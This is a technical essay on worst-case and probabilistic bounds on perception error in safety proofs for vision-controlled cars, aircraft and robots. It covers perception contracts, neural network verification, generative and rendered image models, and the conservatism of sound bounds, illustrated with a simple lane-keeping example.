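# Worst-case and probabilistic bounds on perception error in closed-loop safety arguments

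## The closed loop, the perception error and the form of the safety argument

Worst-case and probabilistic bounds on perception error state how far a machine's estimate of its situation can be from the truth. The machines are cars, aircraft and robots that steer using a perception module, which is software, now usually a neural network, that turns a sensor reading such as a camera image into numbers such as the distance to the lane centre. A worst-case bound holds for every reading allowed by a stated model of the sensor, while a probabilistic bound holds for most readings, such as 99.9% of them, under a distribution that has been sampled. Engineers need a bound of some kind to prove such a machine safe, because the machine acts on its estimates. An error in the estimate from one image displaces the machine, and the next image is taken from the displaced position, so the proof has to account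 for the effect of each error on later images and actions.

### The loop and its notation

Control engineers call this arrangement a closed loop and usually describe it in discrete time steps. At step t the system has a state x(t), which for a car might hold its position, heading and speed. A sensor s produces a reading that depends on the state and on conditions e in the environment, such as the light, the weather and the road surface. The perception module h turns the reading into an estimate, and the controller g turns the estimate into an action, for example a steering angle. The dynamics f, meaning the physics of the vehicle, then determine the next state from the present state and the action. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, write one round of the loop in a single line:

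x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( s( x(t), e ) ) ) )

The main example is an electric car that keeps its lane in simulation. The sensor reading is a colour image of 512 × 256 pixels. LaneNet, a lane-detection neural network, identifies the pixels that belong to lane markings. Further code fits curves to those pixels and computes the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the lane. A short, standard steering rule uses only these two values.

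The perception error v(t) is the estimate minus the true value. If the module estimates the whole state, the controller receives x(t) + v(t), and the loop becomes

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( x(t) + v(t) ) )

The camera, the weather and the network have dropped out of the formula. Whatever they do to the car, they do through v.

A smaller car makes the arithmetic visible. Let its state be a single number, the offset x in metres from the lane centre, and let the controller at each step move the car back by a fifth of the offset that it reads. It reads x + v, so the next offset is x − 0.2(x + v), or

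x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.2v(t)

The car is safe as long as it stays within 0.9 m of the centre. With perfect perception, its offset from the centre shrinks by a fifth at every step, so a car that starts within this limit stays within it.

### A component without a specification

An engineer can specify what most parts of this loop should do and check each part against its specification, but the perception module is an exception. Its specification would be roughly that, for every image the camera can take from offset x, the output lies within a given number of centimetres of x. Checking a network against this requires a description of all those images. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can give such a description formally, because there is no formal specification of which images correspond to which true state. Hsieh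 and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay in its lane, a plain requirement even though a "lane" is hard to define by the brightness of pixels. They add that in a real system the engineers may not know all the environmental conditions that matter, that these conditions may change over time, and that their effect on the image is also unknown.

The size of the perception system is a separate obstacle. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a landing system that uses neural networks and classical computer vision to guide an aircraft down a 3° slope from 2,300 m out. The paper describes this pipeline as well beyond what neural network verification tools can handle, although the surrounding dynamics and controller can be analyzed with ordinary formal methods. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025)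 identifies two barriers to assessing such systems: the continuing lack of meaningful specifications for neural networks, and the need to account for how images are formed, including the effects of light and weather.

Some researchers write down the set of images for narrow scenes and simple cameras, and derive worst-case bounds from it. Where that isn't feasible, the requirement on the perception module has to come from how much error the closed loop can tolerate.

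### Envelopes, reachable sets and invariant sets

An error envelope is a claimed bound b on the perception error, so that |v(t)| ≤ b. The bound may vary with the state, in which case it is written b(x).

The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at that time, given any permitted starting state and any sequence of errors within the envelope. If the small car starts at the lane centre, it can be up to 0.2b away after one step, 0.36b after two, and b(1 − 0.8^t) after t steps. If none of the reachable sets up to time T contains an unsafe state, the car is safe up to time T.

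Safety at all times is easier to prove by finding an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, as long as the assumptions hold. In the lane example, the interval |x| ≤ b is invariant. From any point inside it, the next offset is at most 0.8b + 0.2b = b, so the car stays in the interval at every later step. By the same calculation, any interval |x| ≤ c with c ≥ b is also invariant, so the car does not have to start close to the centre.

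*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a related object, the control invariant set, a set of safe states from each of which some action keeps the system in the set. This property is weaker because it guarantees only that such an action exists. A controller acting on a wrong estimate may choose a different action, so the safety argument still needs a claim about the size of the error.

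How much error the loop tolerates depends on where the car is. The small car stays within 0.9 m at the next step if 0.8|x| + 0.2|v| ≤ 0.9, that is, |v| ≤ 4.5 − 4|x|. It can therefore tolerate a reading that is 4.5 m out at the lane centre, but only 0.9 m out in the harmful direction at the edge of the safe region. Astorga and colleagues observe the same pattern in their lane-keeping vehicle, which has more room for error when it is in the middle of the lane and aligned with the road than when it is at the edge or at an angle.

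### The perception contract

A perception contract, a term coined by Astorga and colleagues, turns this tolerance into a requirement on the module. Li and colleagues' definition has two conditions and uses a map M that assigns each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. In the simplest case, M(x) contains all values within b(x) of the true value.

- Conformance: for every state in a given region and every environment in a given range, the module's actual estimate lies in M(x).
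- Correctness: if the controller may receive any estimate in M(x), whichever one is worst, the system still meets its safety requirement.

Either condition is easy to meet by itself. Every module conforms to a large enough M, but that conformance proves nothing about the car. If M contains only the true value, the car is as safe as it would be with perfect perception, but no real module conforms. A useful contract needs an M that is large enough for a real module to conform to and small enough to guarantee that the car is safe, and sometimes no such M exists.

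When both conditions hold, safety follows by a short induction. Suppose that the proof of correctness uses an invariant set R of safe states, and that conformance holds throughout R. The car starts in R. The module's estimate lies in M(x) by conformance, so the next state lies in R by correctness, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. Li and colleagues state a version that uses reachable sets, in which conformance must hold wherever the real system can go. They point out that this looks circular, because the proof is meant to establish where the system can go. However, the proof can start from a crude overestimate of where the system can go and then use the contract to derive a much tighter limit.

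Hsieh and colleagues described the idea a year before it was named. They set out to verify the car with a simple approximation M in place of the real perception pipeline. If M covers every estimate that the pipeline can produce, in every state and environment, they call it an abstraction, and anything proved about the simplified car also holds for the real one. They concede, however, that formally linking a real pipeline to its approximation is "well beyond available verification techniques".

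They instead build M to guarantee correctness, then measure how well LaneNet conforms to it. They divide the car's possible offsets and angles into a grid. In each cell they fit the centre of M to data by linear regression, which accounts for any systematic bias that LaneNet has there. An optimisation program then finds how far M can spread from that centre before it includes an estimate that would lead the controller to break the invariant. They check correctness again by running a program-analysis tool on the controller's actual code. To measure conformance, they take at least 300 simulated images per cell and calculate the share of LaneNet's estimates that fall inside M, which they call the empirical precision. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, gives 90% confidence that the true share is at most 0.062 below the measured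 share.

The confidence applies to each cell separately. Hsieh and colleagues' finest grid has 160 cells, so on average up to 16 of the lower limits could be wrong. In their introduction, they call the system safe in cells where the precision is over 90%. Their own definition does not support this, since an abstraction must cover every estimate and a precision of 90% leaves one in ten outside. Later in the paper, they warn against reading the precision as the probability that the car is safe, because the sampled images are not guaranteed to follow the same distribution as images on the road.

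Precision was worst around the lane centre, where the car is safest, because the invariant required that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. If the small car must meet the same requirement, |x(t+1)| ≤ |x(t)|, the tolerable error in the harmful direction shrinks to |v| ≤ |x|, which is zero at the centre. The interval |x| ≤ 0.9 tolerates an error of 4.5 m there, so the acceptable error depends partly on the proof. Hsieh and colleagues regard the low precision at the centre as harmless, since a car there is in no danger. Astorga and colleagues avoid it by requiring progress towards the centre only when the car is some distance away.

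Astorga and colleagues also change the order of construction, starting from a finite set of images with known true states. They run the perception module on these images and look for a logical formula that holds for every pair of true and estimated states and still preserves the invariant. A learning program proposes formulas as decision trees, and a verification program checks each one and returns a counterexample if it fails. The resulting contracts set thresholds on sums of true and estimated offsets and angles, and Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could have written them. They report that the contracts generalise well to test images from the lane-keeping vehicle and from a robot that drives between rows of crops.

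Their proof separates two tasks. The first is to show that the system is safe if the module meets the contract, which existing verification methods can do. The second is to show that the module meets the contract, and they write that nobody can formally prove this. They recommend extensive testing, together with monitoring where extra sensors can measure the true state. Li and colleagues define conformance as holding in every state and environment, but accept that real modules are unlikely to conform perfectly. Their algorithm is designed to reach a chosen probability of conformance under a sampling distribution, and it narrows the range of environments until the contract is correct or it finds a counterexample. It flagged a low sun as one of the possible dangers.

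### Three premises

Stripped of its notation, a safety argument of this type has three premises.

1. The engineers have a true description of the dynamics and the controller.
2. The perception error lies in the envelope at every step.
3. If the error lies in the envelope at every step, the system stays safe.

The premises logically imply that the system stays safe. The description in premise 1 may be loose, provided it allows for everything the real vehicle can do. For example, a model of a car may permit a certain amount of skidding without predicting when the car skids. Premise 3, the correctness of the contract, is a mathematical question once premise 1 is in place. Premise 2 depends on the network, the camera and the weather, and the dispute is over how to support it.

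Miao and colleagues simulated 45 driving scenarios, with varying weather and roads, in which a cruise-control system that relied on LaneNet and the object detector Yolo broke its safety requirement. Because the true state is not available while a car is driving, they used the contract in reverse to infer which states could have produced the perception module's estimate. The controller then acted on the riskiest of those states. This preserved safety in 33 of the 45 scenarios, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took 2.8% longer on average. They suggested, with some caution, that the other 12 failed because the contract, having been learned from data, did not fully conform. The results do not measure how often the system would be safe in ordinary driving, since the uncorrected system failed in all 45 scenarios, but they do suggest that a protection derived from an envelope can fail when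 the envelope is wrong.

The small car example shows why people disagree about premise 2. Suppose the car's perception module can be wrong by as much as 1.2 m at any offset, but is wrong by at most 0.3 m on 99.9% of images.

With b = 1.2 m, no image violates the envelope, so premise 2 is secure, but premise 3 is false because the invariant interval reaches 1.2 m, beyond the safe limit of 0.9 m. A better analysis cannot make premise 3 true if the envelope is all we know about the error. The envelope allows readings that are off by 1.2 m in the same direction at every step, and such errors would carry the car from the lane centre to about 0.95 m by the seventh step. We cannot tell from this bound whether the module would ever produce seven such errors in a row.

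With b = 0.3, it is easy to show that as long as the envelope holds, a car that starts within 0.3 m of the centre stays within 0.3 m, and a car that starts anywhere in the safe region stays in that region. But one image in a thousand violates the envelope. From the first such image on, premise 2 is false, and the argument supports no conclusion about whether the car stays safe.

Any constant envelope up to 0.9 m would satisfy premise 3, but only one of 1.2 m or more covers every image. There is therefore no proof for this car that uses a sound bound, meaning one that no input in the stated model violates. Using 0.9 m gives a proof with a premise that is sometimes false, so we also need to state how often it is false (the violation rate ε, here 0.001), under what distribution, and with what confidence that the sampled data were representative.

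### The same choice in older control theory

Control theorists were choosing between worst-case and probabilistic descriptions of error long before cameras and neural networks entered the loop. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, treated measurement errors as unknown except for a bound on their size or energy. His estimate was therefore an ellipsoid that always contains the true state, an approach he came to through the problem of tracking an evasive target. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), who credit the approach to Witsenhausen, compared it with the more common practice of modelling errors as random noise and describing the state by a probability density. They found that when the bound applies to the total energy of the errors, the equations for the centre and shape of the ellipsoid are those of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. Nearly the same calculation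 could therefore serve both approaches, though the results had different meanings. In the 1990s the same choice arose in robustness analysis, which asks whether a controller still works when the system's parameters vary within given limits. Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, noted that most such problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves them all in a practical time. They showed that accepting high confidence in place of a worst-case guarantee greatly reduces the computation. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, treated the bounded parameters as random and derived how many samples suffice for a chosen accuracy and confidence, a far smaller number than classical results required. Their result depends on the distribution assumed for the parameters,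 and Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, went on to ask which distribution would make the resulting probability meaningful.

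## Worst-case error bounds and the models of possible inputs behind them

A worst-case bound on perception error is a statement about every image, and a proof of it has to specify which images those are. An input model does this by assigning to each state x a set I(x) of sensor readings. A bound b is sound on a region of states, relative to that model, if

|h(r) − x| ≤ b(x) for every state x in the region and every reading r in I(x)

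where h is the perception module. If the module estimates only part of the state, such as the distance to an obstacle, then x on the left-hand side means that part.

This definition does not mention the real vehicle's camera. Let W(x) be the set of readings that camera can produce in state x, in whatever light, weather and traffic the vehicle meets. The safety argument requires the error to stay within b on W(x). A bound that is sound relative to I guarantees this if the containment premise holds, meaning that W(x) lies inside I(x) for every state x the vehicle visits. The premise concerns roads, cameras and weather, so no analysis of the network can show whether it is true.

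The small lane-keeping car's perception module can be wrong by 1.2 m, but its error is at most 0.3 m on 99.9% of images. If an engineer's input model omits the other 0.1%, perhaps because they show a wet road at dusk, a verifier will correctly report 0.3 m as a sound bound for that model, and the proof that the car stays in its lane will succeed. The proof covers only images in the model, so the car can still leave its lane on a wet evening. Adding images to the model can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged, so an engineer who needs a small bound has an incentive to keep the model narrow.

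### How a verifier covers infinitely many images

Even a narrow model, such as all images from offsets between 0.2 m and 0.3 m, contains infinitely many images, so a verifier calculates with ranges. It starts with a range for each pixel, computes a range for each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

Plain ranges lose information quickly. Suppose a pixel t lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes t and another computes 1 − t. Their sum is always 1, but adding the two ranges gives anything from 0 to 2. Tools such as CROWN avoid this by bounding each neuron above and below with linear functions of the input, so that the two t terms cancel. Nonlinear steps still lose some precision. A ReLU, the most common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input y lies between −1 and 1, the verifier can use the line (y + 1)/2 as an upper limit, which is 0.5 too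 high at y = 0. Such approximations can only widen the range, so the final bound is still sound, but it may be larger than the worst error that any image in the input model causes.

Most of these tools were designed for an input model that lets every pixel of one image change by a small amount. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel. To cover such a change, a per-pixel model would have to allow changes so large that the resulting bound would be useless. Closed-loop proofs need a model that links images to states, and researchers have built one in four main ways.

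### Smoothness near the training data

The first way needs no description of the images at all. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, assume that the vehicle follows known linear dynamics and that an unknown function q turns each state into one image. The perception error then depends only on the state: v(x) = h(q(x)) − x. At a training state x_d the engineers have both the true value and the estimate, so they can calculate v(x_d). For any other state x,

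v(x) = v(x_d) + ( v(x) − v(x_d) )

If the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance from x_d, the term in brackets is at most S|x − x_d|, which gives

|v(x)| ≤ |v(x_d)| + S|x − x_d|

The bound is the training error plus a slope S times the distance to the training point, and the engineers can use whichever nearby training point gives the smallest total. Suppose the small car has training images every 10 cm across the lane, with errors of at most 0.1 m, and that S is 2. Every offset is within 5 cm of a training point, so the error is at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 m.

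The bound weakens as the vehicle moves away from the training data, so the controller has to keep the vehicle close to that data. A larger error lets the vehicle stray further, which allows a still larger error. Dean and colleagues design the controller so that each round of this feedback adds less error than the one before, and the total stays finite. To their knowledge, this was the first guarantee of its type for a vision-based control system.

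All of this depends on S. Dean and colleagues estimate it by sampling densely around each training point and taking the steepest slope they observe, Ŝ. The steepest observed slope can't exceed the true maximum and will usually fall short of it, so the estimate errs on the unsafe side. They therefore add a margin:

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ρ/τ) + Lρ/τ

Here ρ is the greatest distance from any state in the neighbourhood to the nearest sample, and L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the error can change between any two states in the neighbourhood. The formula assumes the steepest slope occurs at least τ from the training point. With Ŝ = 2, ρ = 0.5 cm, τ = 5 cm and L = 10, the corrected slope is 3.2 and the small car's bound rises to 0.26 m. With L = 100, the slope is 12.2 and the bound is 0.71 m.

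The correction replaces one unknown constant with another that is at least as large, since L applies to every pair of states and S only to pairs that include the training point. Its benefit is that denser sampling reduces the weight of L, so a rough upper limit on L is enough. But covering a neighbourhood with a radius of 20ρ takes about 20 samples if the state is a single number, and about 160,000 if it has four components. The count does not depend on the number of pixels, which is an advantage of the method.

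But no number of samples is enough to determine L, because the error could rise and fall sharply between any two of them. An engineer can calculate a bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant from its weights, but L also depends on q (the scene and the camera), which Dean and colleagues treat as unknown. The image can change very quickly with position, for example when a road sign comes into view from behind a lorry. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a Lipschitz constant requires further smoothness assumptions.

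The model also allows only one image per state, so the road must look the same from a given position in rain and in sunshine. Dean and colleagues suggest that many of their results extend to random variation in the image if the perception module's response to that variation is bounded; for rain, however, that condition is itself a bound on perception error.

### The geometry of a runway

If a scene is simple enough, engineers can calculate the image from the state. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft that lands using a camera. The runway consists of two parallel edges, 3,000 m long and 40 m apart. The aircraft's state consists of its pitch angle, sideways position, altitude and position along the runway. The camera is an ideal pinhole, which projects a point at sideways distance X and depth Z to an image position proportional to X/Z. The runway edges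 therefore appear twice as far apart from 1,000 m as from 2,000 m. A pixel has the value 1 if a runway edge passes through it and 0 if not.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry then rewrite the camera as a neural network, with weights that they set by hand. They attach it to the front of the controller's network, so that an existing verifier can analyze the two as one network that goes from aircraft state to control action. The difficulty is the division by Z, because a ReLU network can compute only functions made of straight pieces. They solve this by changing coordinates. Instead of the aircraft's position, they use the image positions (ζ1, ζ2) and (ζ3, ζ4) of the two ends of a runway edge, together with a fifth number, ζ5 = ζ1ζ4 − ζ2ζ3. Each state of the aircraft corresponds to exactly one set of these coordinates, so a proof about one description holds for the other. An image point (i, j) lies on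 the line through the two ends when

(ζ2 − ζ4)i + (ζ3 − ζ1)j + ζ5 = 0

For a fixed pixel this expression is linear in the five coordinates, and a ReLU network can evaluate it exactly.

The controller in this system goes straight from image to action without estimating the state, so the verifier bounds the action instead of v. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the coordinate space into small regions. For each region, they use the aircraft's dynamics to work out which actions meet the landing requirements, such as stopping before the end of the runway. The verifier then checks whether the combined network can produce any other action. If it can't do so in any region, the landing is safe for every image the modelled camera can take.

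The modelled camera image contains only two lines on an empty background. Photographs of real runways also contain paint, tyre marks, grass, haze and glare, and the proof doesn't cover any of them. An aircraft could run an edge detector first and pass only the detected lines to the controller, but the detector would then need its own error bound over real photographs, which is the original problem again. Estornell and colleagues add that NNLander-VeriF achieves its exactness by limiting changes in the image to combinations of rotation and translation.

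### Images from a generative network

For scenes too complicated to model with hand-written geometry, researchers have trained a second network to generate the images. This generator, G, takes a state x and a few extra numbers z, called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. The input model is I(x) = {G(x, z) : z in Z}, where Z is the set of permitted latent values. A verifier can analyze G like any other network.

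*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this type. Katz and colleagues (2022) studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. A perception network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images, which came from the flight simulator X-Plane. To make verification manageable, they trained a smaller network to imitate the generator and verified the system with that.

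Cai and colleagues (2025) verified the same system and introduced a harder one, a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. Cai and colleagues divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. Their verifier left 38% of the cells undecided for the greyscale version, and they reported no result for the colour version at 20 images a second.

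The latents in these GANs are random numbers without a physical meaning. The greyscale braking generator has four, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof over that range covers some variety of images, but nobody can tell whether they include a low sun. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latents by using a generator that produces exactly one image per state, and presents this as a way to avoid spurious variation. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a generator leaves out the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. Removing meaningless noise makes the analysis easier, but the resulting proof, like that of Dean and colleagues, covers only one appearance of the world.

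Akinwande and colleagues instead give the latents a physical meaning. Their colour model of the braking scene has a single latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°. They collected 13,056 images from 240 drives in the CARLA driving simulator, each labelled with distance, speed and sun altitude, and trained the model on the images from 150 of those drives. The state determines the image's layout, and the latent only rescales and shifts the brightness of whole channels, so changing the sun's altitude is unlikely to move the obstacle. The model has 28,591 parameters and uses only operations that verifiers can bound.

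The following example shows how the verifier carries bounds around the loop. In one cell, distances range from 30 to 30.6 m and speeds from 15 to 15.3 m/s. The verifier bounds every pixel that the generator can produce for those states and any sun altitude, then the distance estimates that the perception network can give for such pixels, and then the braking commands that the controller can give for such estimates. In this benchmark, a command u slows the car at 2.53 + 5.40u m/s², where u = 1 is full braking. If the command is between 0.4 and 0.7, the deceleration is between 4.69 and 6.31 m/s². After one step of 0.05 s, the distance is then between 29.24 and 29.85 m and the speed between 14.68 and 15.07 m/s. The width of the speed range has grown from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s, and the verifier starts the next step from this wider range. The analysis runs for up to 238 steps.

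Several techniques limit this growth. Akinwande and colleagues first simulate thousands of starting points in each cell and mark the cell as falsified if the car hits the obstacle from any of them. They then bound the remaining cells step by step, and split a cell if its bounds are too loose. If that fails, they analyze several steps at once, which preserves the relationships between the steps. Finally, they work backwards from the collision to find which states could lead to it, and check that the forward ranges avoid those states. The table gives the results for the 10,000 cells.

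| Image model | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues' | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour model with sun altitude | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure decides every greyscale cell and over 80% of the colour cells. The backward step contributes most, verifying 3,774 greyscale cells. Akinwande and colleagues had so far analyzed only three of the undecided colour cells. A decided cell can be either verified as safe or falsified, and more than a third of the greyscale cells are falsified. Most of these are falsified because of the limits of the brakes. At full braking the car slows at 7.93 m/s², so in about 32% of the starting states it is too close to stop even with perfect perception.

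The complete greyscale result uses Cai and colleagues' GAN, so its latents have no physical meaning. The colour result has the meaningful latent, but it required changing the car's perception network. The original network used attention layers, and no efficient methods for bounding these exist yet, so Akinwande and colleagues substituted a simpler convolutional network. In 10 GPU-hours their procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m. They do not claim that the proof is secure against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

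The bounds are wider than they need to be because the verifier lets the colour model's latent take a new value at every step, so the modelled sun can rise from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. The bounds are still sound, since the model includes every sequence with a steady sun as well as the impossible ones.

### Rendering a scene

A renderer is a program that computes an image from a scene description and a camera position. If a verifier can bound each operation in the program, it can bound every image from a continuous range of camera positions without needing a trained network to imitate the camera.

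Estornell and colleagues apply this to simple simulated scenes, which they treat as layers of cut-out shapes. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two jointed arms, each arm is a layer whose rotation and position depend on the state. Each layer has a mask α, which is 1 where the arm covers a pixel and 0 elsewhere. The colour of a pixel is α times the arm's colour plus (1 − α) times the colour of whatever is behind it. If the joint angle lies between 40° and 45°, a pixel that the arm covers at every angle in this range has a tight bound, while a pixel that the arm's edge sweeps across can have any colour between arm and background. Estornell and colleagues pass these pixel bounds through the controller and the dynamics, much as in the braking example.

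For colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, computing the image bounds takes about 4 seconds per step for a single pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The resulting reachable sets are useful for several steps, then gradually loosen. The containment premise is close to true here because the world being modelled is itself a program that draws rods and carts. Estornell and colleagues say that a real scene would need a further guarantee to connect it to the simulation.

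Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, extend the idea to realistic scenes. They use Gaussian splats, a format that represents a scene as up to hundreds of thousands of soft-edged, semi-transparent blobs. A program fits the blobs to photographs, so the scene can be a copy of a real place. To find the colour of a pixel, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image, works out the opacity a of each one at that pixel, and blends their colours c from front to back:

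pixel colour = Σ c(i) a(i) × (the product of 1 − a(j) over all blobs j in front of i)

When the camera position is uncertain, two blobs may swap places in the sorted list. A verifier that bounds each place in the list separately can count the same bright blob more than once, and may arrive at colours brighter than white. Li, Ji and colleagues compare every pair of blobs instead of sorting them, which gives the same image for a fixed camera but tighter bounds for a range of cameras. In an example with three blobs, the upper limit on the red value falls from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574. Another step inverts a matrix, and they use a series expansion to tighten its bounds. They prove that the method's bounds contain every image the splat renderer can produce from the given set of scenes and cameras.

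The bounds are loose on larger scenes and movements. Li, Ji and colleagues measure the average distance between the upper and lower colour limits of a pixel, which is 0 if the colour is certain and 1.73 if it could be anything from black to white. When the camera's position varies by 10 cm around a toy bulldozer, the calculated bounds give an average of 0.85 and random sampling gives 0.31. The true figure lies between the two, because sampling underestimates the range and the calculation overestimates it. The calculation takes 45 minutes for an 80 × 80 pixel image.

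A conference paper by the same five researchers, also called *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds neural radiance fields, in which a network stores the colour and density of each point in the scene. The researchers also pass the bounded images through perception networks. In one experiment on perception error, they divided a camera's movement into small intervals and counted those in which a network's estimate of an object's position provably stays within 20% of the true value. For an aeroplane in a splat scene, they could prove this for 23.3% of the intervals, while sampling found no violation in 52.4%. The difference, 29.1% of the intervals, may contain violations that sampling missed, or the bounds may be too loose to prove a true claim. For a truck in a neural radiance field, the figures were much closer, at 70.0% and 75.1%. These results are for single images, and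 Ji and colleagues leave the certification of visual control to future work.

### Whether real images lie inside the model

All of these proofs cover images generated by a formula or a program, whereas a vehicle on the road has to handle real camera images. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces, and that they have trained and tested it only on simulated images. Ji and colleagues list as a limitation that the reconstructed scene must accurately represent reality. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes whether splats and neural radiance fields are sound stand-ins for real images as an open question.

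For the generative models, the available measurements suggest that containment, taken literally, fails. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator images from drives held out of the training data. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the colour model's root-mean-square error was 0.118, about 30 of the 255 levels in an ordinary digital image. At any one state, only the sun's altitude varies the model's output, so its possible images form a curve in a 3,072-dimensional space of pixel values. A camera image is very unlikely to lie exactly on that curve.

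The greyscale GAN is further off, with an error of 0.186 and a structural similarity score of 0.449. Structural similarity measures whether the shapes in two images match, and identical images score 1. Akinwande and colleagues' own greyscale model scored 0.713 and their colour model 0.823. The only braking result that decides every cell therefore applies to images that reproduce the scene's average brightness but lose most of its structure.

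We could weaken the premise to require only that every real image be close to a generated one. The verifier would then have to include all images within some distance of each generated image. Covering a typical frame in the colour test would mean letting pixels change by around 30 brightness levels, and by more for the worst frames. This would bring back the pixel-by-pixel model and the loose bounds that Estornell and colleagues warned of.

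The safety argument requires the perception module to make similar errors on real and generated images, even if the images differ. Akinwande and colleagues plot the median of the module's estimates for each set of images, with a band containing the middle half of the values. This comparison is more relevant than pixel error, but a worst-case bound depends on the extremes, and the band leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values.

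In either form, the evidence for containment is statistical. An average over held-out images applies to other images only if the sample is representative. The colour test has 2,487 frames, but they come from only 50 drives, each with one sun altitude. Even if every frame had been inside the model and the drives were a random sample of the conditions the car will meet, up to 5.8% of drives could still contain an image outside the model, at 95% confidence. The proof would still be a worst-case proof for the generated images, but its application to the car would be probabilistic. Some researchers accept this openly. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* starts from statistical soundness of its model and then tests the model again in each new environment, while *QuantileGS* (2026) proposes statistical bounds on the colour errors of splat renderings.

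Santa Cruz and Shoukry offer the best defence of explicit models. They object that other researchers had replaced the perception system with approximations tested only on samples, without any formal guarantee. Physical models of cameras already existed but had proved too complex for designing high-performance vision systems. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that these models can still be used to verify systems designed from data. An engineer who reads their runway model can see that it has no haze, object to that, and add it. It is much harder to work out which conditions are missing from ten thousand test images. The dynamics in a safety proof are also only a model, and engineers accept them after similar criticism and testing.

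I think this is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but it doesn't establish that any particular model contains the real images. It also applies more strongly to some models than to others. The runway model is easy to inspect because it is so simple, but that simplicity also means it leaves out most of what a camera sees. With the sun-altitude model, an engineer can check which conditions the proof is meant to cover, but can't tell from 28,591 weights whether the image for a sun at 10° looks like a road with the sun at 10°. Refinement can also take a lot of compute. The colour analysis, with a single latent, was still unfinished after 550 GPU-hours, and rain, fog and oncoming headlights would each need at least one more latent.

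## Why a sound bound can leave no usable controller

Even if the engineers have proved a sound bound over an input model that nobody disputes, the proof that the vehicle is safe can still fail for any of three reasons, which are often all called conservatism. The small car, which must stay within 0.9 m of the lane centre, illustrates all three.

The perception module may really be wrong by 1.2 m on some images. The bound is then exact, and the error itself is too large for any controller to be usable.

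Or the module's error may never exceed 0.6 m, while the verifier can prove only a bound of 1.2 m because it rounds outwards at each layer of the network. The car is safe, because the interval |x| ≤ 0.6 is invariant, but the engineers can't prove it from the verifier's bound.

Even if the envelope is tight, at 0.3 m, the reachability analysis may add slack. A program that works with plain ranges computes the next offset as x − 0.2(x + v) and treats the two x's as unrelated numbers. From |x| ≤ 0.3 it gets |x| ≤ 0.42 after one step, then 0.56, 0.74 and 0.94, so by the fourth step the computed range extends outside the safe region, although the real car never goes beyond 0.3 m. In this example, collecting the x terms into 0.8x before computing the ranges easily fixes the problem.

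### When the error itself is too large

If the 1.2 m is real, an engineer might try retuning the controller. Let it correct a fraction k of the offset that it reads, instead of always a fifth:

x(t+1) = (1 − k)x(t) − k v(t)

If 0 < k ≤ 1, a car within |x| ≤ c can be up to (1 − k)c + 1.2k from the centre after one step. This is at most c only if c ≥ 1.2, so every such controller has the same smallest invariant interval, 1.2 m on each side of the centre. The safe region is narrower than that. A smaller k only delays the exit. If the readings are off by 1.2 m in the same direction at every step, a car that starts at the centre leaves the safe region at the third step with k = 0.5, at the seventh with k = 0.2 and at the 69th with k = 0.02. Values of k above 1 make the car overshoot, which widens the invariant interval.

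With k = 0 the car ignores its camera and stays where it is. That is safe only because nothing in this model pushes the car sideways. If a crosswind can move it by up to 2 cm per step in either direction, no controller can keep it safe, even one that remembers every past reading.

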